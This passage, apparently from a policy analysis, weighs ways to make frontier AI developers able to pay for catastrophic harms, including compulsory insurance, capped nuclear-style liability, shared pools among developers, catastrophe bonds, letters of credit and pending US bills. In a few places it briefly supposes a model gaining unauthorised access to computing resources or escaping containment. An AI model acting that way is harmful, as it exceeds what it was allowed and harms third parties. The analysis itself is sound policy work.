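Insurers are starting to take similar steps to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. One of Berkley's proposed exclusions applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

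These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they could also lead to more lawsuits against developers. An uninsured hospital that loses a lawsuit over a model's mistake has more reason to sue the developer to recover the money. If the hospital cannot pay, its patients may sue the developer themselves.

#### New policies

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company that arranges insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, covers losses when an AI product performs badly, and has advertised limits of up to $25m. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Such policies suit a company whose chatbot gives customers wrong prices, because an insurer can test the chatbot, estimate how often it makes mistakes and limit the cost of each one.

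A frontier model is harder to insure because thousands of companies may use it. Suppose an insurer sells $25m policies to 1,000 of them. If their losses are independent and 1% make a full claim each year, the insurer can expect to pay about $250m a year. But if a flaw in the model leads all 1,000 to make full claims at once, the insurer owes $25bn. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

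#### Developers' own cover

The best public evidence on developers' insurance is an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks. Other people familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300m would pay for 30% of a $1bn loss, 1.5% of a $20bn loss and 0.03% of a $1tn loss. It is also less than the $500m that private insurers provide for a single nuclear site.

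According to the same report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims and creating a captive insurer. Either step could keep some money from being spent on computing before a court ruled. But unless a captive bought reinsurance, victims would still rely on OpenAI's own money.

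## Designing a guarantee for frontier AI developers

A developer's own promise to pay adds no money, and outside insurers currently offer little cover. Four proposals would therefore create new sources of compensation for victims of an AI disaster. They differ over whether the money should come from competing insurers, a single insurer, rival developers or investors.

### The proposals

#### Compulsory insurance

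Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount and check that insurers could pay, while the insurers judged how safe each developer was. This is an alternative to independent verification organisations, private firms that would check developers' safety under a government licence. Developers would usually choose and pay these firms, so Weil expects them to be as lenient as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, may have to pay for the damage caused by an unsafe developer it approved. Weil notes that Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

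A policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business rather than one model. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run or released a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), or if a model turned out to have unexpected capabilities. Ordinary updates would not trigger a reassessment.

Weil does not expect premiums to reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can lose no more than its capital. Insurers would therefore have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and public regulators would still oversee the most extreme risks.

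#### Nuclear-style liability

In 2024 Trout proposed special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of failure, or whether they hit critical infrastructure. As in the nuclear industry, liability would be strict, capped and exclusive to the developer, so a business using its model would not owe damages. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent accidents most cheaply, especially as models act more independently. Having one defendant also reduces litigation and limits insurers' total exposure, which lets them offer more cover. The cap would keep premiums affordable.

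Trout would make insurance compulsory partly because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance makes developers pay a definite premium now for losses that may occur later.

In a 2025 article, Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, gives two conditions under which insurance reduces harm even though it leaves firms with less to lose. First, something must already make firms too careless. In frontier AI, Trout points to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and safety research that competitors can use without paying for it. Second, the insurer must be able to correct the problem, which depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Insurance has the most potential to help with catastrophes that harm outsiders rather than customers.

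Trout prefers that a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, cover a few large developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would bar developers from relying on captive insurers that bring in no outside money.

Weil, by contrast, relies on competition to make insurers price risk accurately. That works for frequent losses, because an insurer that charges too little soon loses money on claims. With five customers and perhaps one disaster in 50 years, an insurer could undercharge for decades and look successful. Trout's single insurer is therefore the better choice for catastrophes, although the government would have to stop it from overcharging. A mutual has less reason to overcharge, because its customers own it, but those owners may all be overconfident in the same way.

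#### Shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer causes a disaster and can't pay all the damages, the other developers should cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which charge surviving insurers to pay the policyholders of an insurer that has failed.

Sharing the bill among developers would make more money available and give each developer a reason to watch its rivals. Friedman argues that it would also ease the competitive race, in which a developer that slows down to improve safety risks falling behind. Developers with a shared bill could gain from exchanging safety tools and agreeing on common precautions. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for such agreements.

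Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, its models' size and its AI revenue. These inputs mainly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on precautions would owe the same share. The formula would also need results from safety inspections to reward safety as Friedman expects.

#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake risks to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. Developers would pay the investors each year, and those with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay more. After a defined disaster, some or all of the money would go towards damages, and the investors would lose that amount.

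The proposal assumes that the bonds would lose 2% of their value in an average year. Investors would want a further four to six times that amount for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers paid $10m each, the $50m would support roughly $350m to $500m of cover.

The money from the bonds would be available even if every developer failed, and victims would not depend on an insurer's solvency. But $500m would cover only 2.5% of a $20bn loss. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years. An AI disaster would probably also lower the value of investors' shares in technology companies, which makes these bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds.

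### What the bills require

The main federal bill does not yet include any of these proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would not require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or prove solvency. Large developers would have to register every year, but they would report only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not financial accounts.

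The bill also takes the opposite approach to Weil's on verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, but disaster victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury that it caused through wilful misconduct.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals Congress had by December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The comparison mentions no insurance requirement in any of them. Without a guarantee, developers could still be liable for more than they can pay, which is the judgment-proof problem.

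Other proposals concentrate on safety too. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require testing, safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for licensing AI companies includes "AI Bonds", which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes as payments to the public from taxes and penalties, so they do not guarantee anyone's debts.

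California, New York and Illinois built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. A state could probably add an insurance requirement under the SAFE AI Act, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as "a floor – not a ceiling". The July FRONTIER Act would have made this harder by barring new state rules on outside auditing of developers, which might have included inspections by an insurer.

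### The design choices

#### Who needs cover

The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, over three years, earn more than $5bn in revenue and spend at least $10bn on AI. A guarantee requirement should not depend on meeting both thresholds, because a company that spent $20bn on a model for its own researchers and sold nothing would be exempt, even though the model could still break into other companies' computers. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by applying to developers that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold.

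The bill counts affiliated companies together, so a developer could not avoid the duty by splitting up. But it lets officials only raise the thresholds, not lower them, even if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

Cover should begin before training, because a model can cause harm before it is released. Weil cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face that exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment.

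#### How much, and in what form

The rocket-launch method would need a reliable model of the losses from frontier AI failures, and nobody has one, so a fixed sum that is reviewed regularly is more practical for now.

Suppose the law covers five developers and is meant to provide $20bn after any one accident. Each developer must have $5bn of primary cover. If an accident exhausts the responsible developer's cover, all five, including that developer, pay $3bn each into a pool.

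Insurers alone probably could not provide $5bn per developer, since an executive at one broker thought they could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single company. A developer might therefore combine $500m of insurance with $4.5bn in letters of credit. It could back its $3bn share of the pool with another letter of credit.

| Part of the guarantee | Assumed yearly price | Yearly cost per developer |
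|---|---|---|
| $500m of insurance | 10% to 14%, as for catastrophe bonds | $50m to $70m |
| $4.5bn of letters of credit | 1.75% | $79m |
| $3bn letter of credit for the pool | 1.75% | $53m |
| **Total** | | **About $180m to $200m** |

The cost would be roughly 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $68bn at its third-quarter rate. This estimate is uncertain because 1.75% is a 2018 price for offshore oil companies, and banks might charge an AI developer more or demand cash collateral.

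The developer would have to repay its bank for any money paid out under the letters of credit, so it would keep most of its reason to be careful. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer, but a much weaker one than if it stood to lose the full $5bn. As the insurance market grows, the law could require insurance to make up a larger share of the guarantee.

#### The financial test

The authority might accept a developer's own promise for the $3bn pool share if the developer passed a financial test. Unlike the existing tests, this one should count commitments to buy computing power.

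The November share sale brought Anthropic's tangible net worth to at most $265bn. Anthropic would still owe about 70% of the value of seven large contracts, or $441bn, if it cancelled them. Subtracting the full $441bn, which would make its net worth negative, is too harsh because other buyers would pay for some of that computing power. If resale recovered half the price, the test would subtract about $220bn and leave $45bn. Anthropic could then guarantee about $7.4bn for itself under the sixfold rule for hazardous-waste sites.

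If resale recovered only 40%, almost nothing would be left. Resale prices would probably be lowest after an AI disaster, because many developers would want less computing power at once. A test that depends so heavily on a guess about resale prices is a poor basis for a promise, so the authority should require letters of credit for at least most of the pool share.

#### Quarterly reports

The authority would still need to know whether a developer could meet claims above its guarantee and keep renewing it. Yearly accounts are too slow for this. Between the end of June and November 2026, before its share sale, Anthropic's cash apparently fell by as much as $36bn, more than the whole $20bn scheme.

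A quarterly liquidity report could list:

- cash and short-term investments, leaving out anything that secures a loan
- payments due within one year and within five, showing which ones the developer can cancel
- new borrowing, and promises to pay other companies' debts
- every policy and letter of credit, with its expiry date and any claims against it

Banks and insurers should confirm the first and last items directly to the authority. Credit downgrades, cancellation notices and any event that makes an insurer reassess the risk should be reported as they happen rather than in the next report.

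The chief executive and chief financial officer should both certify the report. Jayapal's framework already calls for executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, so adding finances would be a small change. Signing without reasonable grounds should be an offence, as it is for British solvency declarations.

#### Penalties and lapses

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that gave false information when registering would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65m a year. If the same penalty applied to false claims about cover, a developer would save money by lying even if it were always caught, because the letters of credit above cost about $131m a year. The bill allows penalties of up to $1m a day for false statements in safety reports. That maximum, $365m a year, would deter false claims about cover if the authority caught more than about 36% of them.

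If a developer's cover lapses, the authority needs the power to stop it from training or releasing models. Congress could build on the bill's registration rule, which bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating frontier models without a current registration. It could make proof of cover part of that registration. The bill's emergency orders would not help, because they require an imminent catastrophic risk.

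A developer's cover should stay in force for 120 days after a cancellation notice, as with hazardous-waste guarantees, because an immediate shutdown would hurt customers and cut off the revenue the developer needs to buy new cover. During that time the developer could keep serving existing models but could not begin a frontier training run or release a new model. If it still had no replacement when the cover ended, it would have to stop operating its models too.

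#### Paying claims

Victims should be able to claim directly from insurers and banks, which should not be able to refuse payment on the grounds that the developer lied to them. The rules also need to define what counts as one accident, and losses from the same flaw in a model should count together. If a flaw harms 1,000 companies over six months, treating each loss separately could mean that none is large enough to trigger the pool.

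AI Frontiers describes a trade-off over when a catastrophe bond should pay. Waiting for a court is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing resources, is faster but may release money when nobody is liable. The proposal is to move the money into escrow after the event and pay it out once a court confirms liability. The pool could work this way too, with early payments for urgent needs such as medical care.

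### A $50bn loss

Suppose one developer's model causes $50bn of damage, and a court holds the developer liable for all of it. The second column assumes that two pool members have no letters of credit and cannot pay their shares.

| | All five developers pay | Two cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer's primary cover | $5bn | $5bn |
| Pool, at $3bn per developer | $15bn | $9bn |
| **Total from the scheme** | **$20bn** | **$14bn** |
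| Still unpaid | $30bn | $36bn |
| Share of each claim paid | 40% | 28% |

Two developers could quite plausibly fail at once. The accident might ruin the developer responsible, and frightened customers and investors might abandon a rival. Letters of credit would keep the total at $20bn, because banks would pay the missing $6bn. The other three developers could instead cover the shortfall by paying $5bn each rather than $3bn, but that might endanger them as well.

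Who bears the last $30bn depends on whether the law caps liability. Without a cap, victims could claim it from the responsible developer, and a developer with $40bn to spare could pay them in full. With a $20bn cap, victims would lose the $30bn unless the government paid.

Friedman would normally make the responsible developer pay everything it could before its rivals paid anything. That is fairer to the rivals, but victims might wait years while a court worked out what the developer could afford. The pool could instead pay first and recover the money from the developer later. Friedman suggests a similar approach, treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

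Friedman also worries that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if it were close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous company bought its assets. But any developer could claim to be too valuable to fail, so exceptions would weaken the threat of bankruptcy. A bankruptcy court can also keep useful research going while shareholders lose their money.

### Objections and replies

#### No fund could cover the worst losses

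Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and both Weil and Friedman warn that an AI disaster could cost as much. A $20bn scheme would cover about 0.1% of that.

Weil replies that insurance should cover the losses private money can pay for, and that many precautions against those losses also prevent worse ones. Better containment, for example, makes both a $1bn cyberattack and a far larger disaster less likely. This is plausible for security and monitoring, but an insurer covering only $500m has little reason to pay for a precaution that matters only in a $1tn disaster, so safety regulation would have to require such precautions.

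Weil also suggests punitive damages for near misses. If a developer's recklessness created a 1% chance of a $50bn disaster that did not happen, a court could award $500m. The developer could pay that even if it could not have paid $50bn. But it would be difficult to prove that the chance was 1% rather than 0.1%, and at 0.1% the award would be only $50m.

For losses above the private limit, Weil points to the US terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares losses up to a total of $100bn a year. A similar programme would help victims, but developers would have less reason to take care unless the government charged them for it.

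#### Insurers have no claims history

AI Frontiers argues that insurers cannot price extreme AI risks without a stable record of past losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had such records. Insurers can look at a model's training, safety tests and uses, and charge more when the evidence is poor. Developers would then have a reason to make their systems easier to inspect. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Insurers could use the auditors' findings.

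These examples show that insurers can sell such cover, but not that they can price it accurately. If the yearly chance of a full $5bn loss is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, the fair premium is somewhere between $5m and $250m. Insurers may be better at ranking developers by their visible precautions than at estimating the overall danger, and a ranking would be enough to reward the safer ones.

#### Harm may be hard to trace

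Criminals might use several models in one attack, or a customer might remove a model's safeguards. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product-liability laws are strong enough. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability would achieve little if courts rarely held any developer liable.

Trout's exclusive liability would settle whether the developer or the user pays, but victims would still have to show which model caused the harm. The law could require developers to keep secure records of what their models did. If an attack used three developers' models and nobody could tell how much damage each model caused, each developer could owe a third of the compensation.

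A catastrophe bond could avoid the question by paying when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set amount. But this would weaken each developer's reason to be careful, because a safe developer would share the cost of a dangerous one's accidents.

#### The rules might protect the largest companies

For a developer with revenue of $5bn over three years, or about $1.7bn a year, a yearly bill of $200m would take 12% of revenue, compared with 0.3% for Anthropic. The developer's bank might also want $7.5bn in cash before issuing the letters of credit, more than the developer's revenue for all three years.

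Trout replies that frontier AI tends towards a few large companies anyway. Weil replies that a developer that can't afford the insurance premium for its practices should change them. Weil's argument works if the premium reflects how dangerous those practices are. It is much weaker for a letter of credit, whose cost depends on a company's finances, because a small, careful developer could pay more than a large, reckless one.

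The authority could reduce the problem by requiring lower sums from developers whose models have limited capabilities, and raising the sums when those capabilities increase. It should also control admission to any mutual or pool, since existing members could otherwise keep out competitors by setting needlessly expensive safety standards.

#### Some developers would remain outside

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not weights that people have downloaded. Its insurer could stop renewing the policy while thousands of copies were still in use. A developer that releases weights should therefore provide cover that continues after the policy ends, perhaps by paying into a trust before the release. Nobody can say how long the trust would need to last, and people who modify the model may create dangers the developer could not foresee.

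Foreign developers create a similar problem. The United States can demand proof of insurance from foreign ships because they enter its ports. It could likewise require a foreign developer to have cover before selling access to its model in the country, or require large American companies that host the model to provide the cover. Neither rule would apply to someone who downloaded the weights and ran them privately. A public fund could compensate people harmed by such use, but it would not make the developer more careful.

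#### Insured developers might take less care

Sceptics of relying on insurers point to cases where insurers undercharged to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. A shared pool has a further weakness, because a developer's rivals pay most of the cost of its accidents.

Friedman replies that developers that can't cover the harm they cause already leave part of the cost to victims. The pool would move that cost to other developers, who would have a reason to complain about recklessness and the expertise to recognise it. In the $20bn scheme, a rival with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that triggered the pool would cost every other member an expected $30m a year. That gives members a substantial incentive to watch one another, but they would not willingly open their laboratories to rivals. An independent inspectorate like the nuclear industry's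 would need to inspect the laboratories and keep its findings from competitors.

#### A cap might be a subsidy

With liability capped at $20bn, the developer responsible for the $50bn accident would lose $7.5bn, made up of $4.5bn repaid to the bank and $3bn owed to the pool. Without a cap, it could lose up to $37.5bn after the insurer and the other developers had paid. The cap would therefore save a rich developer as much as $30bn at the victims' expense.

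Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could be expected to pay. Trout's 2024 paper suggested that a cap much above $200bn would make developers less active but no more careful. But Anthropic now has roughly $214bn in cash and short-term investments, so even a $200bn cap might protect money that victims could otherwise claim.

A $20bn cap on liability would fail Trout's own test. The law could instead require developers to guarantee at least $20bn and leave them liable for losses above that amount. Insurers don't need a cap on the developer's liability to limit their own losses, because each policy already limits what they pay out.
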